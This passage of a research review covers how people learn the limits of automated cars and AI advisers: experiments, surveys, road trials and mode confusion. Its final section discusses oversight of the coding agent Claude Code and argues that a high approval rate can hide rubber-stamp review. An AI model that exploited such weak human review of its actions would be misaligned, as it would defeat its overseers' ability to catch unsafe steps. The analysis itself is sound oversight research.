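The most useful next experiment would repeat the comparison in *First encounters with the automated vehicle* with many more people, split into four groups. One group would get the lesson before the drive, one during it, one at both times and one not at all. The group taught at both times matters because a car maker could combine the two. A short lesson at the dealer could cover who watches the road, and the car could teach the rest as situations arise.

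The experiments so far are too small to settle the question. Two weeks later, Boelhouwer and colleagues had 11 drivers per group and observed dangerous decision rates of 14% and 5%. If these are the true rates, a study would need about 153 decisions per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, or about 40 drivers making four decisions each. In practice it would need more drivers, because one driver's decisions tend to resemble each other.

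Researchers should also assign drivers to lessons at random. The AAA Foundation's *The impact of drivers' mental models of advanced vehicle technologies on safety* compared 39 drivers who had detailed training in adaptive cruise control with 39 who had only the basics, but it used a screening questionnaire to assign them to groups. Any later difference between the groups could come from what the drivers already knew.

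Tests after two or three weeks are better than tests on the same day, but participants in these experiments mostly didn't use the system in between. An owner would drive the car during those weeks, usually without incident. A more realistic study would bring people back for many uneventful drives before staging a failure. The AAA Foundation's *Change in Mental Models of ADAS in Relation to Quantity and Quality of Exposure* came closer to this by following 16 new users of adaptive cruise control over repeated simulator drives.

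The final drives should include limits that no lesson covered. In the tutor experiment, five of the eight dangerous decisions in the last session came at a junction where an emergency vehicle ran a red light, a scene absent from the first session. The tutor's users made two of those errors and the brochure group made three, so there is little sign that either lesson prepared people for a new kind of problem.

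Researchers also need to record where drivers look while a message is playing, and sometimes to stage a hazard at that moment. Otherwise a tutor could seem safe only because no hazard arose while it was talking. Another useful trial would change the car's behaviour between sessions, as a software update does. Boelhouwer and colleagues think an in-car tutor is well suited to explaining such changes, because the maker can update it along with the car, but their participants drove the same system throughout.

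## Experiments with AI advisers and human-machine teams

An AI adviser suggests an answer and leaves the decision to a person. That person can learn how to do the task, and can also learn about the system by noticing when its suggestions are right. For example, a nurse who uses software to judge photographs of moles might get better at recognising melanoma without learning anything about the software, or might discover that the software does badly on blurred photographs.

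Researchers measure what the nurse has learned about moles by taking the software away and seeing how well she does alone. They usually measure what she has learned about the software by comparing how often she accepts its advice when it is right and when it is wrong. That comparison also depends on what she knows about moles, because a nurse who recognises melanoma herself can reject wrong advice without knowing anything about the software.

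### Learning the task

*Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) tested whether people learn about nutrition from an AI adviser. Participants saw pairs of meals and chose the one with more of a given nutrient, such as fat. Three questions depended on each fact, such as avocados being high in fat. Participants answered one before getting help, one with help and one afterwards. The score was the improvement as a share of the improvement possible, so someone who went from 50% to 75% correct scored 0.5.

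Three experiments, with 221 to 268 people each, tried three designs for the adviser. Each experiment also included two kinds of feedback without AI.

| Help | Improvement with the help | Improvement afterwards, without it |
|---|---|---|
| "Correct" or "not quite" after answering | 0.11 to 0.17 | 0.14 to 0.19 |
| The same feedback plus an explanation | 0.14 to 0.18 | 0.32 to 0.35 |
| AI recommendation with an explanation | 0.34 | 0.21 |
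| Own answer first, then the AI recommendation and explanation | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| AI explanation without a recommendation | 0.42 | 0.34 |

Every AI design helped people while they were using it, but they learned more than from simple feedback only when the AI gave an explanation and left them to work out the answer. Asking people to commit to an answer first did not help them learn, which surprised the researchers. When the researchers repeated the experiment with new participants, they found the same result for explanations alone. However, participants answered the final questions only minutes after receiving help, and the simulated adviser was always right, so they could not learn when to doubt it.

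Buçinca and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, used an adviser that was sometimes wrong. Their 628 participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional people, such as Natalie, a retired 62-year-old who wanted more muscle and flexibility. An ordinary explanation would give the reasons pilates suits her, while a contrastive explanation included the points that many people would choose resistance training and that pilates does more for flexibility. The researchers trained a model on other laypeople's choices to predict the answer a participant probably had in mind.

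Participants answered 14 questions with the adviser, which was right on 10 of them, and then five without it. After adjustment for initial knowledge, those who had received contrastive explanations got 47% of the final questions right, compared with 39% for those who had received ordinary explanations and 32% for those who never had an adviser. Contrastive explanations taught participants more about exercise but did not help them spot bad advice. When the adviser was wrong, participants chose its answer 58% of the time with either kind of explanation.

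The design made bad advice hard to spot. When the adviser was wrong, the alternative it mentioned was wrong too. Its wrong answers were also the ones laypeople were most likely to give, so some participants would have chosen them without advice. Even so, the wrong advice lowered accuracy. People who received it got 14% of the questions right, while people without an adviser got 29% right on the same kind of question.

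Modern assistants can do the whole task, which leaves the user even less to work out. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied software developers learning an unfamiliar programming library. According to an account published by the AI company Anthropic, the 52 participants were mostly junior engineers. They had 35 minutes to write two features, and half had an assistant that could produce correct code on request. On a quiz taken afterwards without AI, the group with the assistant averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The group with the assistant finished the coding about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that chance could explain.

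Seven participants asked the assistant only conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves. They averaged 65% on the quiz and took about 22 minutes. Four who let it write all the code averaged 39% and took 19.5 minutes. Four who relied on it to find and fix their errors averaged 24% and took 31 minutes. These groups are tiny. Participants also chose their own approach, so those who asked conceptual questions may have been better learners to begin with.

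The quiz gap was widest for debugging, a skill developers need to catch an AI assistant's mistakes. Learning less about the task can therefore also leave them less able to supervise the assistant.

A user's results with an adviser can hide how little she has learned. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) had 124 people solve puzzles by using clues to put six objects in order. Participants worked alone, then for 20 minutes with or without access to AI hints, then alone again. Each hint gave the correct position of one object and deducted a fraction of a point, and the researchers randomly varied the size of the deduction.

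From the first phase to the last, people without AI improved by 1.95 correct objects per minute, those with expensive hints by 1.66, and those with cheap hints by 1.32. The difference between cheap hints and no AI was not statistically significant. When the researchers predicted performance in the last phase from performance in the middle one, they overestimated people who had taken hints and underestimated those who had not. People who reasoned longer before asking for a hint tended to improve more, though the researchers did not assign them to do so.

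*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) finds that, across controlled experiments, AI help often improves immediate performance while unaided ability stays flat or falls. The outcome depends heavily on how people interact with the AI. An employer who sees only finished work therefore can't tell whether the staff are learning.

### Learning when the adviser is right

Onboarding is training in how to work with a particular AI model before using it. Mozannar and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, built lessons from people's earlier decisions. A program searched those decisions for groups of similar cases in which people relied on the AI too much or too little. A language model then described each group in words, for example as clear, uncongested highways at night. Each group became a lesson with three steps:

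1. The learner judged an example with the AI's answer in view.
2. She found out whether she was right and whether the AI was right.
3. She read the description of the group, how accurate people and the AI were on it, and whether to use the AI's answer there.

At the end, learners repeated the lessons they had got wrong.

In one test, participants looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs of roads. Working alone, people and the AI were each right about 79% of the time. When people used the AI, those who had taken the lessons were right 82.6% of the time, and those who had not were right 77.2% of the time. Even the people without lessons had read a card listing the AI's accuracy on different kinds of photograph, such as 90% on those with more than five traffic lights and 62% on those with one to four. Reading these figures was evidently not enough to make people using the AI more accurate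 than the AI alone.

It is less clear what the lessons taught, because they gave people practice at finding traffic lights as well as information about the AI. People who took a simpler course, with examples and feedback but no descriptions, reached 80.4%. The remaining difference of 2.2 points has a standard error of about 1.9, so chance could easily explain it.

In a second test, participants answered multiple-choice questions with advice from the language model GPT-3.5. The lessons made no difference. Participants answered 74.4% of questions correctly after the lessons and 75.0% without them. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that people had less to gain from the lessons here because the AI was far more accurate than they were (73% against 53%) and its explanations often showed its uncertainty.

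The researchers also tried prompts during the work that told people whether to use the AI's answer on each case. Adding these prompts to the lessons on traffic lights did not improve accuracy. On the multiple-choice questions, people who had only the prompts scored 69.8%, about five points below those who had neither prompts nor lessons, though this difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Unlike the prompts, the lessons let people make a judgement and then see whether it was right.

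Warning people about a model's limits in general terms seems to do little to calibrate their trust in it. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, asked 418 people in Britain to assess an AI's judgements of 15 skin lesions. Each judgement came with a melanoma score, a reliability score and a map of the parts of the image that influenced it. Before they started, one group learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's answer. Other groups saw examples of confident judgements, unconfident ones, both or neither. The warning had small and inconsistent effects on how closely people's ratings matched the AI's performance, and the kind of example made little difference.

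Ventura and colleagues found no evidence that the match improved over the 15 cases, but their statistical models of this change did not produce reliable results. Participants also never saw the correct diagnoses, so if the AI confidently called a melanoma harmless, they had no way of knowing it was wrong.

The researchers concluded that the particular cases people saw mattered more than the introduction. Part of that result comes from their measure, which was the distance between a person's rating and the AI's accuracy. If everyone gives a rating of 70%, but the AI is right on 70% of one set of cases and 50% of another, the distance is zero for the first set and 20 points for the second, even though nobody noticed a difference. The set of cases explained about 31% of the variation in these distances for trust, but only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves. The 6% figure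 is a better guide to how much people responded to what they saw.

An adviser can also display a confidence level with each piece of advice. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) reports a test of this with 131 students, who chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions. A program recommended one of the vehicles and was right 75% of the time. For about half the students, it also displayed its confidence in the recommendation, as either "somewhat" or "highly" confident. This information made no overall difference to accuracy, speed, workload or trust.

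Students did use it, however. When the program was only somewhat confident, they rejected more of its wrong advice but also more of its right advice. In signal detection terms, they moved their threshold for accepting advice but became no better overall at telling good advice from bad. Tatasciore and colleagues describe an earlier study in which many pilots always rejected low-confidence advice about ice on the aircraft, even though some of it was right.

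When there are only two options, rejecting low-confidence advice is more accurate than following it only if the advice is wrong more than half the time. If the advice is right 60% of the time, a person who always rejects it will be right 40% of the time. It is better to treat low confidence as a signal to check the advice, which requires time and enough knowledge of the task.

### When the model changes

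An update can make this knowledge out of date, even if the new model is better on average. Suppose someone looks for traffic lights in a set of photographs, half of them crowded (more than five lights) and half sparse (one to four). The old model's figures come from the card that Mozannar and colleagues used, and the new model's are invented.

| Photographs | Old model | New model | Person alone |
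|---|---|---|---|
| More than five lights | 90% | 75% | 72% |
| One to four lights | 62% | 85% | 72% |
| Average | 76% | 80% | 72% |

With the old model, a user learns to accept its answer on crowded photographs and rely on her own judgment on sparse ones, which makes her right 81% of the time. If she keeps the same rule after the update, her accuracy falls to 73.5%, although the model has improved by four points. Even if she learns to accept all the new model's answers, she reaches only 80%, because its strengths no longer make up for her weaknesses as well.

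*Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a trade-off between performance and compatibility. In the example above, a notice telling her that the model is now more accurate would be true but would encourage the wrong conclusion about crowded photographs. She needs to know which kinds of case the model now handles better or worse.

Experiments rarely examine this kind of change. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of ways to measure reliance on AI, finds that most measures cover one-off interactions and that researchers have paid less attention to systems whose performance changes. The closest evidence here comes from *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023). Before each block of missions, Gegoff and colleagues told people how reliable an adviser would be, whereas a real update may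 change an adviser's errors without anyone telling the user how. According to Tatasciore and colleagues' summary of the results, more information about the adviser's reasoning helped people use a less reliable adviser, but did not stop them from accepting wrong advice from a highly reliable one.

### Showing operators more

Researchers call a system transparent when it shows people its reasoning, intentions or predictions. In the vehicle experiments, the less transparent display showed how much weight the program gave to travel time, fuel and the risk of discovery. The more transparent display also showed how the program had calculated each vehicle's scores and which conditions, such as rain, it had considered. In the 2024 experiment, students with the more transparent display used the advice more accurately, decided faster and reported less workload.

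Later results were less favourable. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, let people choose how much to see on each mission. They chose the fuller display 41% of the time, more often when a mission seemed difficult, but their decisions were no more accurate than with a fixed display. When everyone had to use the fuller display, they decided faster but no more accurately. When the researchers combined all their experiments on this task, transparency still improved accuracy. A drawback in some of the earlier experiments was that people with more information became more inclined to agree with the program.

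Operators made these gains while they could see the fuller display, so the gains do not show that they learned how the program fails. If the program overlooks rain, the calculation on the display omits the rain symbol, and an attentive operator can spot the mistake without knowing that the program often overlooks rain.

Evidence that transparency improves situation awareness is mixed. In *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, Van de Merwe and colleagues (2022) reviewed 17 experiments, nine of which measured situation awareness. Some found an improvement and others found no effect. For example, crews working with uncrewed aircraft scored better on SAGAT probes. In a study of nuclear control rooms, the improvement was in SART self-ratings, which are weaker evidence.

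More information can also overload people. For *Trust Exercises and Automation Transparency* (2021), Bond, Glenister and colleagues built a game that imitated the work of a tactical coordinator on a US Navy patrol aircraft. The 45 participants gave spoken orders to two fishing drones, while three other drones reported what they had detected. When a drone could not drop its line, the least transparent version reported only "Error". The middle version added that the problem was with deployment, and the fullest version also gave the cause, such as running out of spotted bait.

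Participants with the fullest reports did not catch more fish or answer more SAGAT questions correctly, but they reported a higher workload than those with the shortest reports. The researchers think the long messages kept people listening when they wanted to give orders. With 14 to 16 people in each group, the experiment could have been too small to detect a moderate benefit.

The wording of the orders made more difference. Some participants wrote their own commands before the game and others memorised a fixed set. Those who wrote their own averaged fishing scores of 0.57, compared with 0.39 for those who memorised the set, and made fewer speech errors. Bond and colleagues suggest that writing the commands may have helped people understand how the drones worked. But familiar words are also easier to remember, so the higher scores may have had little to do with understanding.

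A display can show people the situation the AI is judging instead of explaining the AI. In the spacecraft-landing experiment by Srivastava and colleagues, some of the 90 participants saw the weather, the satellite positions and the angle of entry before they judged a landing plan. Their initial judgments typically matched the AI adviser's in 80% to 95% of cases, compared with 60% to 85% for participants who did not see this information. After hearing the advice, all groups agreed with it about 90% of the time.

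The researchers concluded that the extra information reduced over-reliance, because fewer people had to change their minds to match the adviser. But the adviser was always right, so people who changed their minds made the correct choice. The experiment shows that the extra information helped people judge the landing more accurately, but not whether they would have rejected bad advice.

Operators can have poor awareness before they get any AI help. In *Human Autonomy Teaming and AI Metacognition in Maritime Threat Assessment* (Schulze, Gallant and colleagues, 2026), 35 people classified simulated vessels as friendly, uncertain or suspect by counting suspicious features, which changed during each 12-minute session. They classified about 81% correctly but missed between a quarter and two-fifths of the suspect vessels. On true-or-false questions about the situation after each session, they averaged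 57% to 67%, where guessing would give 50%, and were somewhat overconfident.

The researchers plan to add an aid that estimates its own reliability in different situations. Without the current baseline figures, they might later blame the aid for poor awareness that was already there. They should measure operators' awareness of the aid separately from their awareness of the vessels, because an operator can know which vessels are suspect without knowing when the aid is likely to misclassify one.

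### From single decisions to continuous control

Participants in these experiments can learn about a system much more easily than car owners can, because they see it fail far more often. An adviser that is wrong on a quarter of 200 missions gives each participant about 50 mistakes to learn from in one experiment. Driving simulators also present failures more often than ordinary driving does. Participants' success in learning about an adviser is therefore weak evidence that drivers will learn from experience about limits they rarely encounter.

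The user's role is also different. An adviser usually waits for a decision, so its mistake does no harm until the person accepts it. A car in Level 2 keeps moving, so its mistake takes effect unless the commuter notices the problem and acts in time. A display that improves decisions at a desk might take too long to read on a motorway. The drone game is a better guide to that risk than the nutrition quiz, because events in the game continued while people listened.

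The distinction between the two kinds of learning does apply to driving. A driver can get better at spotting hazards without learning which ones her car misses, so a study of driver training needs to test both. In the nutrition experiments, people learned from explanations they received after they had answered. A car could similarly wait until the driver has parked to explain a lane-keeping error. This would avoid distracting her, although she might by then have forgotten what the road looked like.

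## Surveys and observation of people using deployed systems

Experimenters decide what participants learn beforehand and when the system fails, while car owners have only what the dealer told them about the system and what they encounter on the road. To find out what these owners know, researchers can survey large numbers of drivers or observe smaller numbers in traffic, sometimes for weeks. Companies that make software agents also record what their users do. None of these methods gives researchers the control of an experiment, but they can show how people behave in ordinary use, when no failure has been planned.

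### Who is in control after the driver steps in?

A driver who taps the brake in Level 2 needs to know what she has just switched off. In *Who is performing the driving tasks after interventions?*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2024) asked 838 drivers about situations like this in an online survey. Most of the drivers lived in the United States or Britain.

The survey described seven scenarios. In three, the car is in Level 2 and the driver presses the brake, turns the steering wheel or presses the accelerator. In another three, the driver does the same things in Level 3, and in the last, a Level 3 car issues a take-over request. For each scenario, respondents said whether the driver or the car would then mainly control the speed, the distance to the car ahead and the steering. They also said whether they would keep their hands on the wheel.

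| What the driver does | Driver controls speed (Level 2 / Level 3) | Driver controls distance (Level 2 / Level 3) | Driver steers (Level 2 / Level 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presses the brake | 87% / 83% | 85% / 74% | 77% / 52% |
| Turns the wheel | 46% / 43% | 47% / 43% | 94% / 85% |
| Presses the accelerator | 86% / 82% | 73% / 67% | 44% / 41% |

The researchers checked the Level 2 answers against the owner's manuals of cars from nine brands. In all nine, braking switches off the automatic control of speed and distance. By that standard, 13% of respondents were wrong about speed and 15% about distance. A driver who makes this mistake could tap the brake behind a lorry, wait for the car to keep its distance, and run into the lorry.

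In all nine cars, speed and distance control stay on when the driver turns the wheel, but nearly half the respondents thought the driver would take over both. Usually, drivers with this misunderstanding would only be surprised that the car held its speed. The surprise could be worse on an exit ramp, as Degani found when the cruise control he had forgotten about started controlling the speed again.

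Other questions have no single correct answer. Braking also switches off the steering assistance in five of the nine cars but leaves it on in the other four. The survey named no brand, so some respondents may have accurately described a car they knew. The word "mainly" is also ambiguous, because a driver whose car only nudges the wheel could reasonably say she is the one steering. Neither point explains the answers about speed after steering, because nearly half the respondents expected something that none of the nine cars does.

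Respondents were more likely to leave a task to the car in Level 3 than in Level 2, by about eight percentage points on average. The biggest difference was in steering after the driver braked: 48% expected the car to keep steering in Level 3, compared with 23% in Level 2. In Level 3, between 23% and 40% said they would keep their hands off the wheel after stepping in, depending on what they had done, compared with fewer than 1% in Level 2. Almost everyone understood the take-over request, with fewer than 10% thinking the car would keep any of the three tasks. Few respondents had ever used Level 3, so these answers show what a new owner might expect rather than what owners believe after a year.

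Respondents chose "I don't know" less than 3% of the time, which Kim and colleagues interpret as confidence. Respondents could also have been guessing, since they split almost evenly on several questions. Confidence ratings would have helped tell the two apart.

### Does owning the system help?

This survey does not show whether owners do better on such questions, as might be expected, because the researchers did not report answers by experience with the systems. They looked for differences by country, gender and age and found none. Of the 838 respondents, 435 had used adaptive cruise control, 284 had used lane keeping and 229 had used both. Another 56 did not know whether they used adaptive cruise control, so any comparison of owners with non-owners that relies on self-reports would put some people in the wrong group.

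Owning a car with automation may not teach drivers much about it by itself. Kim and colleagues cite research in which most buyers received little or no information about the automation when they collected a new car, and very few made an effort with the manual. They also cite a study by Carney and colleagues in which training improved drivers' understanding of the limits of cruise control more than exposure alone did. If owners did score higher in a survey, part of the difference could be because people who pay extra for automation have probably read about it first. It would be better to test the same people before they buy the car and again some months later.

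Owners pick up habits from the particular system they drive. In *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, compared drivers who were used to different designs. Some systems switch off when the driver tries to share the steering. Drivers used to these were less willing to steer or put their hands on the wheel in tricky situations than drivers whose systems tolerate some manual steering. The first group may have learned correctly that steering ends the assistance, and become less ready to act as a result. A knowledge test would not reveal this problem, because they would answer correctly. Some of the difference may also have existed before the drivers chose their cars.

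### Several modes on a real road

Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson (2025), in *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?*, watched 16 people use a car in manual, Level 2 and Level 3 modes on a public highway in Gothenburg. The Level 2 system was real, but a driver hidden in the back seat simulated Level 3 by controlling the car, a technique known as the Wizard-of-Oz method. All the participants regularly drove with adaptive cruise control. Before setting off, they got the sort of introduction a dealer might give to both systems and how to operate them.

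Each person drove for about 45 minutes at up to 80 km/h, with a different display on each half of the route. Four times in each direction, the car offered Level 3 and later asked the driver to take over. Unlike the BMW, this car required hands on the wheel in Level 2.

| What the researchers saw | Times | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Switching Level 2 off by accident | 6 | 3 |
| Trying to start Level 3 where it was unavailable | 19 | 4 or 15 (the paper gives both figures) |
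| Hands off the wheel in Level 2 | 11 | 5 |
| Hands on the wheel in Level 3 | 12 | 3 |
| Unsure of the mode after a take-over request | 3 | 3 |

Some of this confusion faded within the hour. All three drivers who were unsure of the mode after a take-over request were unsure only the first time. Two of them had expected the car to return to Level 2, which they had been using before Level 3, but it switched to manual driving. This mistake is easy to discover because a car in manual driving soon slows down or drifts if the driver does nothing.

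Other errors kept recurring. Drivers who had switched Level 2 off with a pedal noticed some time later that it was off, could not tell why, and did it again. One guessed that something they were pressing was the cause. Drivers also kept trying to start Level 3 in places where it could not work, because the car did not show why it would not start. They could tell that their prediction was wrong, but not what the right one was. In such cases a one-line message ("You pressed the accelerator, so Level 2 is off") might help more than another hour of practice, though the study did not test such a message.

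In two of the 11 cases of drivers taking their hands off the wheel in Level 2, the driver's hands hovered beside it, as if to test whether the car could steer. In the other nine, the driver may have mistaken Level 2 for Level 3, misunderstood the introduction, or carried over a habit from Level 3 while knowing that the mode had changed. The rate is also very uncertain, because five out of 16 drivers is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 11% to 59%. The three people who held the wheel in Level 3 made the safer error. One said they were still trying to work out how the two systems differed, while others may not have trusted the car.

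For safety, the researchers told participants not to brake or steer in Level 3, and to exit it only by pressing two buttons. The researchers therefore could not observe the situations that survey respondents had disagreed about most. Researchers also sat in the car throughout, which probably discouraged some experimentation with the controls.

In an earlier study, *Who's in charge?* (Novakazi, Johansson and colleagues, 2020), 20 drivers used a similar Volvo for about 90 minutes in rush-hour traffic in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2019. The car had a Level 2 system and a simulated Level 4 system, which took over the driving completely in dense traffic and locked the steering wheel. The drivers had read and heard beforehand what each mode could do and who was responsible in it. In interviews afterwards, only two of the 20 described the responsibilities correctly for both modes.

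Most of the drivers erred on the side of caution by feeling responsible in both modes, so the 90% is not simply a failure rate. Ten said they felt responsible in Level 4 because they were in the driver's seat, and four because they could switch the system on and off. Some knew that the car was in charge of the driving but still held themselves accountable for what it did, which a person can do without being confused about the mode. Asking "who has to watch the road?" would have separated this sense of accountability from confusion about the mode better than asking about responsibility.

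The answers about Level 2 are more worrying. Several drivers said they felt they were sharing control with the car, and the better it steered, the less responsible they felt. Until a warning sounded, many overlooked the icon that meant they should hold the wheel. They had been told about their duty an hour earlier, but the car's smooth steering seems to have undermined that instruction throughout the drive.

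Both studies cover first use only. van der Ploeg and colleagues summarise a longer record by Endsley, the developer of SAGAT, who drove a Tesla Model S for six months and noted her own difficulties, most often mode confusion. One cause was that the cruise-control lever sat directly below the turn-signal lever. Several times she meant to change lanes and the car sped up instead. She is one driver, but few people can have known more about the subject, and she still used the wrong lever. In a road study by Banks and colleagues, drivers who were alert and keen to stay in control also often mistook the mode.

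Kim and colleagues describe an on-road study by Wilson and colleagues in which drivers accidentally switched the automation off and failed to notice, although the car displayed the change and sounded an alert. These accidental switch-offs happened early in the trials, so practice may reduce them.

### One car, examined mode by mode

Another approach is to look for moments when a particular car is likely to confuse its driver. Van der Ploeg and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO did this with a BMW 7 Series on roads around Düsseldorf. The Dutch infrastructure ministry wanted to know whether the authorities that approve cars could check for such problems.

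The TNO team separates three causes of mode confusion. A driver may misperceive what the car is doing, for instance by thinking that cruise control slowed the car when an uphill slope did. The driver may also misunderstand how the system works, or understand it but misjudge what that means for safety. According to the TNO report, SWOV's 2025 study makes a simpler distinction between general confusion about how a system works and transient confusion about whether it is on. SWOV tested for both with freeze probes in virtual reality.

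The TNO method begins with the manual:

1. The assessors list every mode and the conditions for using it.
2. They draw a diagram of how the car moves from one mode to another.
3. For each change of mode, they write out every signal that passes between car and driver. They then ask whether the signal could fail to arrive, arrive unnoticed, or be noticed and misunderstood. The driver's signals to the car get the same treatment.
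4. They test the doubtful cases on the road and record the results in a table with a row for each test, showing the starting mode, the expected mode and what happened.

The team uses this table, which they call a test matrix, to assess the car, whereas the questionnaire by Kurpiers and colleagues assesses the driver.

Even the first step showed how much a driver would have to know, because the manual lists more than thirty conditions for the Level 3 feature. These include mobile reception, enough washer fluid for the car's sensors, and a driver who is not wearing gloves. No commuter will keep all of these in mind. Drivers also cannot predict every take-over request by watching the traffic, because there are some conditions they cannot see from their seats.

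On the road, the team found three problems. According to the manual, the car would offer hands-free Level 2 automatically when conditions allowed, so the testers expected it to switch itself on and wondered why it did not. The display showed that the mode was ready, but the car changed to it only when the driver let go of the wheel. The display's message referred to keeping the hands in a comfortable position near the wheel, without directly stating that the driver could let go. In this case, someone who had studied the manual could be more confused than someone who had not.

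The second problem arose a few seconds after a tester switched on Level 3 in slow traffic. The cars ahead pulled away and the BMW prompted him to take over. He pressed the accelerator to the floor, but the car did not respond until he gripped the wheel. In Level 3, the pedals have no effect unless the car detects that the driver is holding the wheel, and he had been touching it too lightly. He believed he had taken control, but the car was working correctly, because the design follows the international regulation for such systems.

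In the survey, only 4% of respondents said they would answer a take-over request by pressing the accelerator, while 73% said they would put their hands on the wheel. The tester who pressed the accelerator had a sensible reason, because the lane in front of him was emptying. Other testers, who had no urgent need to speed up, reached for the wheel and had no trouble. Respondents presumably pictured an ordinary take-over, so their answers may be of little use in predicting what they will do in an unusual one.

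In the third case, the car detected roadworks ahead and displayed a message that Level 3 was "ending soon", with no countdown. The tester took it as an early reminder. The take-over request then came suddenly, but he was watching the road and responded in time. Someone reading a phone could have missed the message, or assumed that "soon" meant half a minute.

These tests identify points at which the car can mislead a well-prepared driver. Because the testers were researchers looking for problems, the results don't measure how often the car misleads owners. The team acknowledges that its table probably missed some conditions that cause confusion. Its researchers found the accelerator problem partly because traffic happened to speed up at the right moment.

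### What drivers learn from attention reminders

Most Level 2 cars remind drivers who seem to have stopped paying attention. A driver may receive hundreds of these reminders in a month, which makes them by far the most common feedback during use. Drivers should therefore learn from the reminders, if people learn from feedback.

*Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) followed 14 people who had never used Level 2 automation. Each had a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month, after 30 minutes of instruction in the parked car and an hour's training on the road. The car monitored attention through the force on the steering wheel. If it detected none for a while, it flashed a blue light and prompted the driver to turn the wheel slightly. If the driver did not respond, it added beeps. If the driver still did not respond, it slowed down and locked the driver out of the automatic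 steering for the rest of the trip.

| Week | First-stage reminders per 1,000 miles | Escalated reminders per 1,000 miles | Lockouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 | 9 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 | 1 |

Over the month, drivers triggered more reminders but let fewer of them escalate. The share of reminders that went beyond the first stage fell from nearly 5% in the first week to less than 1% in the fourth. Someone who saw only the escalations and lockouts would conclude that the drivers had become more attentive.

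In the video recordings, however, drivers spent more time on other activities and looked away from the road more as the weeks passed. In the clips around first-stage reminders, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points between the first week and the last. Mueller and colleagues conclude that drivers had learned the timing of the sequence and used the gaps in it to do other things.

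The drivers did learn something about the system's state. They learned how long the car would wait and which responses it would accept, and they applied this knowledge quickly and accurately. They usually nudged the steering wheel, but in 14% of cases they turned a scroll wheel on it, and in 3% they used a knee or another part of the body. They did not learn, or did not act on, the fact that they had to watch the road between reminders.

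The reminder may be part of the problem, because it responds to force on the wheel and not to attention. In about half of the clips with a first-stage reminder and usable video, the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel when the reminder began. A driver who was holding the wheel and watching the traffic got the same flashing light as one who was eating. The attentive driver could reasonably conclude that the light meant "nudge the wheel" and had little to do with attention. Eight of the nine lockouts with usable video also began with the driver's hands on the wheel. Some of those drivers may have thought that resting a hand there was enough.

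Mueller and colleagues also conclude that if drivers learn a system's constraints this well, better constraints could teach them better habits. A camera that checks where drivers are looking, like the one in the BMW, at least rewards behavior closer to their duty, but they could learn its timing too and glance up just before the reminder. Researchers could test whether drivers had learned their role or only the timing by changing the timing without notice. Drivers who understood why they had to watch would carry on as before, while those who had learned only the timing would start to get more escalated warnings.

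The study has limits. Twelve of the 14 drivers were men, and one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, so the fall in lockouts largely reflects that driver's behaviour. Tesla updated the software during the study period. The clips cover only the moments around reminders, and the published measures describe what the drivers did but don't show what they believed.

Trials with another car gave similar results. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* describes an earlier four-week trial of a Volvo S90, in which drivers using Level 2 were more likely to do things that took their eyes and hands off driving in the last two weeks than in the first two. According to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, the researcher Ian Reagan thought that some drivers might be "getting lulled into a false sense of security".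 The paper's own study repeated the analysis with 29 drivers in three groups. Distraction did not grow in one group, but only because it was high from the start. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* reports that those drivers were distracted more than 30% of the time with the system on, throughout the month.

Over weeks of use, these drivers became fluent with the controls and less attentive to the road. They get a reminder to watch the road every few miles, but they may go the whole month without a failure that would show them why they must.

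### Approvals and interruptions with software agents

Software agents provide much larger records. Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. Depending on its settings, it can ask for permission before each action or act without asking. These settings are modes, and a developer who wrongly believes the agent is set to ask before deleting a folder is experiencing mode confusion.

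Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people's use of an agent's approval settings changes with experience. According to The Decoder, new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and the share rises steadily with experience. Experienced users do not step in much more often than new users.

Anthropic's researchers suggest that trust accumulates gradually. They also note that the product then asked for approval by default, so some users may only have been adjusting it to suit their preference for independence. The Decoder adds that experienced users set more ambitious tasks and that the product kept improving. Disappointed users may also have stopped using it, so the experienced users who remained would be the more trusting ones. All of these would produce the same rising curve, whether or not users had learned when the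 agent fails.

Users' approval of each action is weak evidence that they are supervising the system. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the permission requests they see. The company thinks this suggests that manual review can become habitual, but notes that most requests are probably safe and routine. In its own tests, automatic approval did at least as well as manual review on every measure, and the company has since made it the default on most plans.

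A developer who approves 97% of requests could be supervising the system very well or hardly at all. Suppose 30 of 1,000 requests are unsafe. A careful developer who refuses exactly those 30 has a 97% approval rate, but so does a careless one who refuses 30 at random and lets about 29 of the unsafe requests through. To tell them apart, the company would need to know which requests were unsafe and calculate separate approval rates for safe and unsafe requests, as with the commuter's answers in Level 2 and Level 3.

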